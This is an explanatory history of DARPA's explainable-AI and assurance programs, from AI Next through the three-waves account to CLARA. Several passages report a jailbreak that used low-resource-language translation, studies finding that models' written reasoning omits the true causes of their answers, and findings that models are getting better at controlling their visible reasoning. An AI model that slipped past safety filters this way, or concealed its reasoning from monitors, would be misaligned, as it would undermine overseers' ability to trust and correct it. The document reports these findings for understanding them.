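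A proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, however, and learned systems usually lack one. A programmer can specify that no outside message may reach the flight controls, but nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are a person. Sandeep Neema, who managed DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, wrote "Data is the specification!" on a slide in *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), a set of panel presentations from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory. He also noted that the usual measures of how much of a program its tests cover mean little for a neural network.

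Assured Autonomy was probably the program Walker had in mind in 2017 when he mentioned work on how to verify a machine's answers. Neema's slides divide the program's work into three jobs. Before a mission, developers use proofs and simulated tests to collect evidence that the learned components work. Some of that evidence holds only under stated conditions, so monitors check during the mission whether those conditions are still met. The third job is to assemble all of this into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each claim.

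One of the monitoring methods Neema lists is conformal prediction. In a simple example with invented numbers, developers score 999 test images for how unusual each one is, and the drone scores each new image the same way in flight. If only four of the test images are at least as unusual as the new one, the monitor calculates (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.5%. When the result is below a threshold, say 1%, a simpler controller that engineers understand well can take over and fly the drone home. For images like those in the tests, the monitor will raise a false alarm at most 1% of the time. At one image a second, that is still up to 36 false alarms an hour, so a designer would probably wait for several unusual images in a row.

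Such a monitor might catch the blackout in the earlier example, because a dark town looks different from every town in the tests. But the operator would get the drone back without learning why it had returned or whether it could have coped with the blackout.

### Missions that nobody tested

The usual objection to the case for testing is that no one can test everything. If ten conditions, such as wind, light and jamming, affect a drone's performance and each has five possible settings, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in every combination would take almost three billion flights without a failure.

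The Defense Science Board accepted this and proposed a compromise in which testers would simulate thousands of cases, compare the results statistically with the required standard, and then use real flights to check that the simulator is right about the extreme cases. This works if the simulator includes the conditions that turn out to matter. If its builders never considered that street lamps might be off, the simulator would probably always show them lit.

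The Board considered the department's existing methods inadequate for systems that learn in the field, because the software changes with experience and there may be no single correct answer to test against. Hava Siegelmann, who ran a DARPA program on machines that keep learning, argued in the ARLIS presentations that there is "no way to prepare a training set for all possible futures". Her program's testers used a modified StarCraft II in which they changed the terrain, moved the goals or turned friendly units into enemies mid-game. One of her slides describes adaptive systems as "smarter and impossible to predict". She was explaining why they would be hard to attack, but the same unpredictability would make it harder for an operator to decide when to use one.

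Explanations have this problem too. A debrief describes what the vehicle did on a mission it has already flown, and its reasons may be different on the next one, just as darkness had opposite effects on two vehicles in the earlier example. An operator who learns that a drone avoided a ridge because of wind still has to guess how it would respond to wind in a city.

However, people can use a debrief to decide what to test next. If one shows a drone steering by street lamps, testers can fly it over a dark town, or simulate the flight, and measure how often it fails. The results would show whether the explanation was right and how serious the weakness is. The operator of the supply drone might never have thought of the lamps without the debrief, but would still need the test to confirm the suspicion.

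The Board suggested several ways to bring the two kinds of evidence together. Machines could keep a permanent record of their reasoning for people to audit. A learning system could also come with a history of its training, like a soldier's service record, so that its teammates know what to expect. The Board observed that people are learning systems too, and that the military already knows how to decide when to trust them. The military tests pilots before it lets them fly and debriefs them afterwards.

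By 2021, the Pentagon's testers wanted explanations too. Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of its operational test office, complained in the ARLIS presentations that developers did not design systems for "testability" or "explainability" from the start. He wanted them to build in "explainers" as instruments for the testers, alongside sensors. Zacharias had earlier co-founded Charles River Analytics, one of the XAI program's teams. The test office, DOT&E, listed the program on its website in *XAI* (2022). A chart in DARPA slides from the National Academies shows explanations throughout a system's life, from prototype through verification to after-action reviews. DARPA's 2016 call had already named test operators among the people who would need explanations.

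### The rules since 2023

The Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. The revision kept the requirements for appropriate human judgment over the use of force and for realistic testing, and it required new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface. The revision also applied the department's 2020 AI principles, under which personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology.

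An operator could meet those standards through training and good documentation, without an explanation of any particular decision. So the revised directive is closer to JASON's answer than to Kennedy's. The main point it adopts from the debate about learning systems is that test results no longer hold once the system changes.

The idea of calibrated trust has outlasted the third offset. In slides from June 2025, Sablon (2025), speaking for the Pentagon office in charge of critical technologies, described a plan to bring testing, research and purchasing under common frameworks for evidence of assurance, and to aim for "calibrated levels of trust in human-machine teams". The slides also list a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Meanwhile, DARPA has returned to the underlying technology with its CLARA program, which treats explanation and verification as parts of one problem.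 According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, the program aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, because machine learning alone is difficult to explain and verify, which slows its use in critical military applications.

Other decisions, however, could lead to less testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff by about half, and the department's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritized speed. Fewer tests would also weaken the case for relying on explanations, because testers are best placed to find out whether an explanation is true.

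## The AI Next campaign of 2018

On 7 September 2018, DARPA's director, Steven Walker, closed the agency's sixtieth-anniversary conference by announcing a campaign called AI Next. DARPA (2018) described it as a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in new and existing programs. The campaign was built on the three waves and included the XAI program, then 16 months old. DARPA had justified XAI with the examples of an analyst and an operator who could not understand their machines.

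### Four faults

DARPA's announcement began with the first two waves of AI, which the agency had helped to create, and listed four faults in the second. Second-wave systems need a lot of good training data, cannot adjust when conditions change, come with few guarantees of performance, and cannot explain their results to users. DARPA proposed to fix these faults with a third wave of "contextual adaptation".

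Walker focused on adaptation. Because machines cannot reason about context, he said, their training has to cover every eventuality, which is "not only costly, but ultimately impossible". The supply drone that used street lamps to find its landing sites is a small example of this problem, since its testers never thought of a blackout.

No single change would fix all four faults, though. A drone that adapts to conditions its developers never saw will also do things that nobody has tested, so better adaptation could make guarantees harder to give. A system could learn from a few examples and adapt well but still be opaque. Developers could also add explanations to a second-wave model without reducing its need for data, and in much of the XAI program they tried to add such explanations.

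The wave story was still a good way to present a budget, because it let Walker describe programs that had begun for different reasons as steps toward one goal. It also gave DARPA a role in a field where companies were already spending heavily. Walker promised to build on the companies' work and to take on problems that "carry too much risk or offer too little financial return for industry", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

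### What the $2 billion covered

According to the same article, Walker described a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would include all of DARPA's AI investments. The two descriptions differ slightly on the total, but both include programs already under way. Walker said that 80 of DARPA's 250 programs were related to AI. In its announcement, DARPA counted more than 20 programs trying to advance AI itself and more than 60 applying it to something else, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

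Spread evenly over five years, the campaign comes to about $400 million a year, or 12% of DARPA's $3.4 billion budget for fiscal 2019. The budget figure is from slides by Highnam (2018), the deputy director who led the campaign. DARPA seems to have kept to roughly that level, as C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster 'critical' defense technologies* reports that the agency requested $412 million for AI in fiscal 2023.

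DARPA's annual budget justifications to Congress give some idea of how much of the money was new. The XAI program was part of a project called "Language Understanding and Symbiotic Automation", which DARPA later renamed "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis". In February 2018, before the campaign, DARPA planned to spend about $433 million on this project from fiscal 2019 to 2023. In March 2019 it planned to spend $777 million over the same five years, including $25 million that Congress had added. The increase was about $344 million, which is large for a single project but only about a sixth of the $2 billion. DARPA also had AI programs in other parts of its budget, so the total increase may have been larger, and some of it might have happened without the campaign.

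The figures for the XAI program come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) and its 2018 and 2019 editions. They are in millions of dollars, and each fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | DARPA's request | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | 11.09 |
| 2018 | 23.84 | 17.45 |
| 2019 | 22.00 | 18.83 |
| 2020 | 26.05 | – |

The later figures and the 2020 request add up to about $73 million, which fits the range Gunning's figures implied for the development teams. The true total may differ because these figures cover only applied research, DARPA sometimes paid for a program from more than one budget line, and XAI continued into fiscal 2021, for which the 2019 edition gives only project totals. XAI also received less than DARPA first requested in both 2018 and 2019, so it may not have received the full $26 million requested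 for 2020.

Only the explainable AI money from fiscal 2019 onward could have been part of the campaign. The 2019 figure and the 2020 request together equal 2.2% of the campaign's $2 billion. If DARPA had spent the 2020 amount again in 2021, the share would have been about 3.5%. Explainable AI was therefore a small part of AI Next, although the inability to explain was one of the four faults DARPA used to justify the campaign.

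DARPA was funding both explanation and testing as answers to the operator's problem. For fiscal 2020, it requested almost as much for Assured Autonomy ($25.55 million), the program on proofs, tests and monitors for learning systems, as for XAI. In the 2018 edition, it had called Assured Autonomy "an outgrowth" of XAI.

### Five areas and a fast track

DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, the campaign's web page, divides the work into five areas. The last column below is an interpretation.

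| Area | What DARPA planned | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | Apply AI to military problems and office work | None directly |
| Robust AI | Find out how AI systems fail | Limited guarantees |
| Adversarial AI | Protect systems against altered inputs, corrupted training data and cyber attacks | Limited guarantees |
| High-performance AI | Build faster hardware that uses less power, and reduce the need for labelled data | Need for data |
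| Next-generation AI | Enable systems to explain their actions and reason with common sense | No explanations |

None of the five areas is specifically about adapting to changing conditions, although adaptation was the subject of Walker's main complaint and is part of the third wave's name. Next-generation AI comes closest, because common sense might help a machine cope with a new situation. Most of the other work would improve or apply second-wave systems. DARPA wrote that attackers can easily dupe machine learning systems with changes that would never fool a person, as in the panda example. It also reported that analog hardware, which calculates with continuous physical quantities, had run AI algorithms 1,000 times faster than the best digital processors. Such hardware would be useful for a drone with a small battery, but it would not make the drone's decisions easier to understand.

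The new capabilities included vetting people for security clearances within a week and approving software for military use within a day. DARPA presented both as problems of speed. Applicants whom the vetting system marks as risks are also a new group of people who need an explanation. Like the driver of the flagged vehicle, they might know of an innocent reason for what the system flagged that the official reading the recommendation does not.

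DARPA also wanted explanations from AI outside its next-generation work. In its 2018 budget justification, it requested $9 million for a program on attacks against AI in radio and electronic warfare. It wanted the resulting devices to give "human-understandable explanations" for the actions they suggested, as far as possible. This is sensible, because an operator whose equipment might be under attack has a particular reason to ask what a recommendation is based on.

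DARPA also created a faster way to fund small projects. Under its *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018), published in July, it would announce a topic, give researchers at least 30 days to respond and aim to make awards within 90 days. A project would begin with a feasibility study of three to nine months. If that went well and money was available, DARPA could pay for a proof of concept lasting another nine to 15 months. The whole project could take up to 18 months and cost up to $1 million, including any contribution from the researchers' own organisation.

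The XAI program, by comparison, had taken about two years to go from idea to start of work. The faster method suits questions such as whether a new kind of model can learn a task at all. It is less suitable for finding out whether explanations help people, which requires a working system, an interface and then experiments with users. The XAI teams were to reach the common test problems only after 18 months, so an exploration project would have ended about when the most informative comparisons began.

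### XAI and its sister programs

DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program began before AI Next. DARPA placed it under next-generation AI, alongside common-sense reasoning, and the budget documents contain little sign that this changed the program. The 2019 description of XAI is almost identical to the 2017 one and does not mention waves.

XAI had an earlier connection to common sense. It first appeared in the budget as "Understanding Machine Intelligence". In May 2017, DARPA's plans for it included helping machines use "commonsense reasoning" about the physical world and studying how to combine people and machines into teams. By February 2018, DARPA had moved both tasks, described in nearly the same words, to a new program called Human-Machine Symbiosis, for which it requested about $5 million. The move may explain part of the drop from the $23.84 million that DARPA requested for XAI in 2018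 to the lower figure that followed. It also left XAI closer to what the 2016 call had described.

In his slides from late 2017 or after, Gunning gave one slide each to XAI and three other programs that he classed as third-wave. Big Mechanism, described earlier, assembled causal models of cells from research papers. Communicating with Computers worked on a general system for understanding language and solving problems with a person. Its demonstrations included "Bob", a software agent from Harvard Medical School that worked on biology problems.

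Lifelong Learning Machines, which DARPA announced in 2017, aimed at systems that keep improving while in use. Its main obstacle was catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys what a network learned before. In an invented example, a detector multiplies the time a vehicle has stood still, in tens of minutes, by a weight of 0.5 and flags the vehicle if the result is above 1, so it flags any stop longer than 20 minutes. Developers then train it at a border crossing, where long waits are normal for trucks, and the weight falls to 0.05. The detector now ignores every stop shorter than 200 minutes, including suspicious ones in its original region.

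The three sister programs fit the third wave better than XAI does. Gunning's slide describes third-wave AI as building explanatory models, communicating naturally with people, and learning and reasoning in new situations. Big Mechanism, Communicating with Computers and Lifelong Learning Machines match these three features respectively. XAI has some connection with communication, but it mostly dealt with second-wave models. Lifelong learning could even make models harder to explain. For example, an explanation that the detector flags stops of more than 20 minutes would no longer be correct after the detector's training at the border.

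DARPA launched the Machine Common Sense program in October 2018, a month after Walker's speech. Highnam (2019) described its two approaches in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*. In one, researchers would build models that learn about objects, places and other agents as infants do, and DARPA would compare the models' progress with milestones from developmental psychology. In the other, researchers would build a store of knowledge from the web and other sources and test it on crowdsourced questions about everyday life.

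Highnam presented XAI as a way to help users judge how much to trust a system in various situations, but he said the "real breakthrough" would not come until machines acquired common sense. He gave the example of an AI system advising people in a crisis. It would have to know when to speak and what each person already knew, because people would soon switch off a machine that interrupted them to state the obvious. Explaining a decision well takes the same judgement, because an analyst with 517 flags to review has no use for obvious statements.

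In 2020, slides by Scherlis, the director of the office that ran XAI, still listed it alongside Communicating with Computers, Machine Common Sense, and Learning with Less Labeling, which addressed the need for data. DARPA was using separate programs to address the faults Walker had listed, and nobody had to show that one kind of system could overcome them all.

### From users to colleagues

Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), a report on the original call, presented the case for explainable AI using the examples of the analyst and the operator. Neither appears in the AI Next announcement. Walker instead spoke of "transforming computers from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving". The campaign's web page describes machines that will "function more as colleagues than as tools".

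The change was gradual. The 2016 call already mentioned "artificially intelligent machine partners", and DARPA's budget justification used "colleagues, partners, and teammates" seven months before Walker's speech. But the emphasis affects what counts as success. A program for analysts succeeds if they make better decisions, which an experimenter can measure even when the machine remains a simple tool. If the goal is to build colleagues, more capable machines count as success whether the user's decisions improve or get worse.

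DARPA also used the word "trust" less carefully in 2018. In the subtitle of its announcement it promised "more trusting, collaborative partnerships", whereas in the 2016 call it had asked for appropriate trust. The budget justifications are closer to the announcement. In all three editions, DARPA told Congress that AI systems must explain themselves so that developers, users and senior leaders "feel confident enough to deploy and use" them. This is an argument for adoption, which a persuasive but misleading explanation could also achieve. Highnam's testimony and the XAI program's web page kept the phrase "appropriately trust", so the people closest to the program had not given up the idea.

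Highnam justified XAI to the senators partly by saying that sensors and communication systems produce data faster than people can take it in. DARPA had used almost the same sentence in 2017 and 2018 to justify the whole project that contained XAI. This is a good reason to automate the search through video but a weaker one for explanations, which give a busy person more to read and save time only if they help that person dismiss a false alarm sooner.

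The other new emphasis was competition between countries. DARPA described AI Exploration as a way to help the United States keep "a technological advantage", and made much the same claim about next-generation AI on the campaign's web page. Highnam ended his testimony by stating the aim of pushing the frontiers of AI "ahead of our nation's adversaries". Prabhakar had already told senators in 2016 that the country could not expect another long technological lead, but DARPA had not relied on this argument in its XAI call that year.

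It does not suit the XAI program very well, because DARPA wanted the teams' research and software to be open, so other countries could use the results too. Analysts and operators would benefit from good explanations whether or not a rival had them. Highnam would probably reply that the lead comes from American universities, laboratories and companies, which he thought no other country could match, so openness would do little harm. For AI Exploration, DARPA was more cautious and expected some researchers to need its permission to publish.

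In October 2018, Highnam named the three waves "describe", "recognize" and "explain". The names made the XAI program look more central than its budget suggests. But he placed "explain" above the words "contextual reasoning", and in July 2019, according to DSIAC, he told reporters that the third wave would add context and trust. His slide illustrates explainable AI with the sentence "This is a Russian tank, it has a rounded front fender." An analyst can check the fender in the picture, so the sentence is better than a bare label. To accept the conclusion, the analyst would also have to know that the fender distinguishes Russian tanks from others and that the system had relied on it.

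### The waves in policy documents

DARPA's account of AI history had reached national policy before Launchbury's video came out. In its government-wide research plan of October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council described AI research as passing through three waves and suggested that the field might be entering the third, which would focus on explanatory and more general AI. Launchbury helped draft the plan, so this account was partly DARPA's own.

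Two publications from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, brought the same ideas to lawmakers. One was a technology assessment in March 2018. DSIAC's summary, *GAO Technology Assessment*, says GAO recommended research in areas including computational ethics and explainable AI. The summary describes explainable AI as systems that can inspect why they did something and make adjustments. This differs from DARPA's definition, because a system could examine and correct itself without telling its user anything. DSIAC also refers readers to Launchbury's talk and the XAI program.

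The other was GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to Congress in June 2018. It credits Launchbury with the view that AI is just at the beginning of its third wave, and adds that an important part of this wave will be systems that can adapt to new situations and explain their decisions to users. GAO thus combined adaptation and explanation, as Launchbury had, though the two goals need not go together.

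Because Launchbury was involved in the research plan and GAO cited him, the spread of the idea is evidence of DARPA's influence but does not independently support its account of where AI was going. DARPA was more tentative when offering research funding. In July 2018, a month after GAO told Congress that the third wave was beginning, the agency invited researchers to explore what third-wave technologies "could be".

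## Large language models as a test of the three-waves account

DARPA's account of the three waves was partly a forecast. Officials said that second-wave AI would reason very little, carry almost nothing from one domain to another and need huge numbers of examples, and that a different kind of AI would have to supply what it lacked. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, make it possible to test that forecast. They are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next fragment of a text, over trillions of fragments. By DARPA's definitions, that is second-wave training, on a scale nobody had tried in 2016.

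In *The Trajectory of AI*, a 2023 talk, Launchbury returned to the three waves to make sense of large language models. He writes in the abstract that "many crazy claims are made about them" and that he began using the scheme in 2015 to put his office's research portfolio into context. That purpose supports reading the waves as a way to organize research, which later events cannot prove wrong as they could a forecast. But officials also used the waves to argue for funding, claiming that the second wave would not reach certain abilities by itself, and that claim can turn out to be wrong.

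### The forecast and the record

| Claim about second-wave AI | Language models by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| It needs very large training sets for each task | They do new tasks from a few examples or an instruction, after enormous general training |
| It barely reasons | They have proved long-open theorems and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
| It does not carry knowledge between domains | General-purpose models can control a simulated robot |
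| It cannot adjust when conditions change | An instruction can change their behaviour, but their weights usually stay fixed |
| It is unreliable in single cases | Still true, though less so |
| It cannot explain its results | They give fluent reasons, which may not be the real ones |

The claim about examples began to fail in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3, which could pick up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Given some worked sums, it got about 80% of three-digit additions right. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so the model could not have memorised most of the answers. But it got only about a tenth of five-digit additions right, which suggests that it had not learned the full procedure.

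Four years later, DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), a slide deck on the strategy of the office that had run XAI, stated that language models "aren't learning how to add or multiply; they are memorizing". GPT-3's results do not fit either memorizing or learning arithmetic very well.

Learning from a few examples also requires little data only if the earlier training is not counted. According to the same DARPA slides, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion text fragments, equivalent to about 11.5 copies of Oxford's Bodleian Library. The handwriting program in Launchbury's talk could learn a character from one example because people had built in knowledge about pen strokes, whereas a language model gets its general knowledge from text. Launchbury had hoped that future systems would learn such structure themselves, and language models arguably do, although nobody can read that structure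 from their weights.

The claim about reasoning has fared worst. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A determinant can be computed in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the size of the table. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent. Both companies also supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

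DARPA's 2024 strategy cited a study in which only 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, and under the threat of rogue AI agents it noted "Saving grace so far: planning is hard". That protection is much weaker now, because agents that can complete a day's programming have to plan.

Language models learn mostly from text, so controlling a robot is a reasonable test of transfer. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported tests of general-purpose language models controlling a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. This is far more transfer than Launchbury's table allowed for a second-wave system. But the model failed in the other 39 episodes, and an operator would want to know in advance which ones those would be.

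Adaptation is a mixed case. In the earlier example, developers retrained a detector at a border crossing, and it forgot that long stops mattered elsewhere. A language model doing the same job could read a sentence stating that trucks at this crossing normally wait three hours, apply it there, and return to its old behaviour once the sentence was removed. It would avoid the forgetting but would not keep what it learned. In 2023 DARPA's office predicted that companies would build models that learned continually. By November 2024 DARPA had marked that prediction as unfulfilled, because developers were giving models new documents to consult instead of updating the models themselves.

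Launchbury's phrase "individually unreliable" has held up best. The 2024 slides include a finding that translating a forbidden request into a less common language, without changing its meaning, raised its chance of getting past GPT-4's safety filter from under 1% to 79%. The classifier that labelled a panda picture a gibbon failed in a similar way, after a change that made no difference to what a person would see in the picture.

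### Stated reasons and real ones

In 2016 DARPA complained that learned models gave answers without reasons. Language models readily give reasons, so the complaint in that form is out of date. In *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, Matt Turek asked whether a large model could create an explanation for its answer. His host, Gregory Allen, replied that it could, but that the explanation often "bears no resemblance to the actual cause". Allen thought the problem had changed from giving an explanation to giving a true one.

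In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning that models write out before answering includes what influenced the answer. They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to a particular option. One kind of hint reported that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and another hid the answer in data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

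When a hint changed their answers, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of its explanations and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The other explanations left out the true cause of the answer. Further training that rewarded correct answers on hard problems at first raised the share of explanations that mentioned the hint, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

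Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may acknowledge hints more often. The design also favours unfaithful answers, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. On harder tasks, a model may need to write out intermediate results, as most people do when they multiply two six-digit numbers. Its written steps would then have to contain at least some of the real computation, and a person who reads them could learn something about how it reached the answer.

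That argument is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The Institute says other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. In 2024, DARPA had counted such reasoning as progress, crediting OpenAI's o1 model with letting people "observe the model thinking in a legible way".

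Turek partly defended the machines, telling CSIS that people cannot look inside their own decisions either, and that there is good evidence that they make up explanations afterwards. This is true, but an operator has other ways to judge a human colleague, including shared training and a rough idea of which mistakes people make. Knowing how people go wrong is little help in predicting a machine's mistakes, as when a computer took a toothbrush for a baseball bat.

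He also described a lesson from the XAI program. Users tended to trust an AI system too much if their first experiences with it went well, and too little if they went badly. He suggested looking for the best sequence of early interactions, as a kind of curriculum for the user. A language model that explains itself smoothly from the start is likely to lead new users to trust it too much, however accurate it is.

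DARPA officials expected better reasoning and better explanations to arrive together in the third wave, partly because they used "explanatory" both for a model of the world and for an account of a decision. In language models, reasoning improved enormously, but explanations of decisions became more persuasive without becoming dependable.

### Second wave, third wave or hybrid

People who accept the three-waves account can classify language models in three ways, and the evidence so far rules out none of them.

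The most conservative position is that language models are still second wave: statistical systems with strange failures, as in 2016, but much more impressive. DARPA's office came close to this view in 2024, when it wrote that the "[s]tatistical nature of current models means they aren't trustworthy". This reading explains the jailbreaks and the failed robot episodes. It has much more trouble explaining the proof of VP ≠ VNP, because the proof was not in anybody's training data and "minimal reasoning" does not describe proving a new theorem.

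Another position is that scale has delivered the third wave. Turek explained the argument to CSIS as the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that models become more intelligent as they get larger and train on more data, because predicting text very well requires an underlying model of the world. Arithmetic shows why this could be true. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. A network could store all the answers, but learning to add takes far less storage and also works on unfamiliar sums, so training that rewards good prediction will tend to favour it. On this view, training on text about weather, engines and people produces explanatory models of them in the same way.

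Excellent prediction does not require a correct model of the world when the test cases resemble the training cases. The network trained on two spheres, described earlier, passed every test despite having learned the wrong boundary. Turek said in 2024 that he did not know where the ceiling was. He was sceptical that existing approaches guaranteed a good enough world model for human-level intelligence, and said he was less certain about the right technical approach than at any other time in his career.

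The remaining position is that current systems are hybrids. Developers now add reinforcement learning, search tools, the ability to run programs and, for mathematics, proof checkers. Lean applies fixed logical rules that people wrote, which makes it a first-wave program. A simple calculation shows how much such a partner can contribute. Suppose a model's attempts to prove some statement are correct only 1% of the time, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts is correct is

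1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

and the checker will pick out the correct one. A very unreliable generator and a perfectly reliable judge together make a reliable system. A checker cannot supply the idea for a proof, though, and for a hard theorem a model without any grasp of the subject would be right far less than 1% of the time.

DARPA's own classifications do not settle whether a language model combined with search, reinforcement learning or a proof assistant belongs to the third wave. Prabhakar classed AlphaGo as second-wave although it combined neural networks with search, and the 2016 call listed reinforcement learning among the opaque machine learning techniques. By those precedents, adding search or reinforcement learning leaves a system in the second wave. But Launchbury said that the first two waves would have to be brought together, and a language model that works with the proof assistant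 Lean combines them.

Experiments could separate the readings better than definitions can. To test the hybrid reading, researchers could remove a model's tools and checkers and measure how much of its performance remains. Suppose a model proves 40 of 100 new statements with a checker. If it still proves 35 without one, the checker contributed little, but if it proves only five, most of its performance depended on the hybrid. Because a checker may also have graded the model's work during training, the fairest comparison would include a model trained without one.

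The other two readings differ about what happens to errors as models grow. Suppose that a much larger model cuts its error rate on familiar kinds of problem from 10% to 1%. If its error rate on unfamiliar kinds also falls, from 40% to 4%, that supports the idea that scale produces a model of the world. A fall from 40% to only 35% would suggest a second-wave system that has been trained on more cases. Unfamiliar problems are hard to find for models trained on almost everything. Open problems in mathematics are among the cleanest, since nobody had written down the answers, and the 2026 results on them favour the more generous readings. But mathematics is also where a checker helps most. Robots in changed surroundings would be a more informative test for DARPA's purposes, because they have no checker comparable to Lean.

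### DARPA after AI Next

DARPA itself has hedged. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, it announced AI Forward, an initiative to rethink its AI research. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Kathleen Fisher, who directed the Information Innovation Office, says that existing AI "struggles with being trustworthy" and that "we struggle with understanding why it works in some cases". Her complaint resembles the one in the 2016 call, though she is concerned more with researchers' understanding than with users'. By then roughly 70% of DARPA's programs involved AI in some way, compared with 80 of 250 (32%) when Walker announced AI Next.

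About 200 people attended two workshops that summer, where they produced some 800 ideas and narrowed them to 35. One idea was to introduce friction into work with AI, so that people would think through its output "instead of being lulled by its confident tone of voice". Another was to give systems the ability to reason about their own strengths and weaknesses. In its XAI call, DARPA had sought systems that could convey these to users. DARPA planned three small exploratory projects as a result of the workshops. One of them, FACT, appears in its 2024 slides and concerns dialogue between people and AI that avoids "over-trust".

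At CSIS in March 2024, Turek recommended that DARPA invest in both large language models and smaller hybrid systems. He said large language models might lead to very general intelligence, and the military would then need to know what to do with them. But the better investment might be hybrid systems that people can inspect, that need less data, and that run on devices with no connection to a data centre. The agency's AI Cyber Challenge was already combining language models from companies such as Google and OpenAI with older symbolic tools for analysing software. Allen noted that none of the teams in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, which Launchbury had credited to first-wave methods, had used machine learning.

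By November 2024 the office had a firmer view and told applicants, "We don't believe the scaling hypothesis is all you need". DARPA also argued that industry would not solve the military's problems, because companies have massive data and their mistakes do little harm, while the military has limited data and its mistakes can be very serious. The argument about mistakes has held up better than the doubts about reasoning, since choosing a wrong target is still much more serious than a shopping assistant making a wrong recommendation.

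DARPA also funds work on guarantees through *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ), which seeks mathematical foundations for predicting what generative AI can do. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, the abstract of a 2026 keynote, program manager Shafto writes that evaluation is almost entirely empirical, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". The test operator in the 2016 example faced the same problem with a drone.

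Other programs try to build the hybrid on purpose. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) describes one, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), as a deep integration of first-wave and second-wave methods. ANSR's budget for fiscal 2023 to 2026 totals about $47 million, somewhat less than XAI's. DARPA opened a newer program, CLARA, to proposals in February 2026. The program page, DARPA's *CLARA*, criticises the industry's habit of tacking reasoning tools onto a language model for giving only weak assurance. CLARA's teams are to put logic inside the learning system instead.

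In his slides *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, program manager Grosof (2026) rates the two kinds of AI much as Launchbury's table did. Machine learning applies broadly and converses well but is error-prone and weak on explanation, whereas automated reasoning is verifiable and explains itself but applies narrowly. Over 24 months, CLARA teams must produce systems that give an automatic proof with every answer and make no more errors than the best existing method. A person should be able to expand the proof level by level, with each step expanding into no more than about ten. This resembles what a doctor could do with MYCIN by typing HOW.

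The main technical obstacle is the amount of computation. Suppose a system has to reason about 600 statements, each true or false with some probability. A table giving the probability of every combination would have 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, each group needs a table of only 2¹⁰ (1,024) entries, for a total of 61,440. Grosof proposes using this kind of structure to keep the reasoning fast. The saving depends on the groups being independent, but in the field a single cause such as fog can affect many sensors at once.

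A proof also cannot guarantee that the facts it starts from are correct. Grosof's example of a guardrail is a rule against attacking a target that is too close to a school bus. A proof can show that the system applied the rule, but a neural network still has to recognise the bus. At CSIS, Turek described stickers that could make a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. The system could then validly prove that it must hold its fire, but the conclusion would be wrong. The proof would still be useful, because an analyst could see the claim "school bus" in it and check it against the picture.

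In June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched a program more directly linked to XAI. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), universities will work on 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to attack, using the models and computing power of leading AI companies. The interpretability work is meant to "move beyond explanations in routine settings toward operational interpretability". DARPA does not define the phrase there, but the goal suggests that officials think the problem XAI took up in 2016 is still unsolved in operational use, where it matters most.

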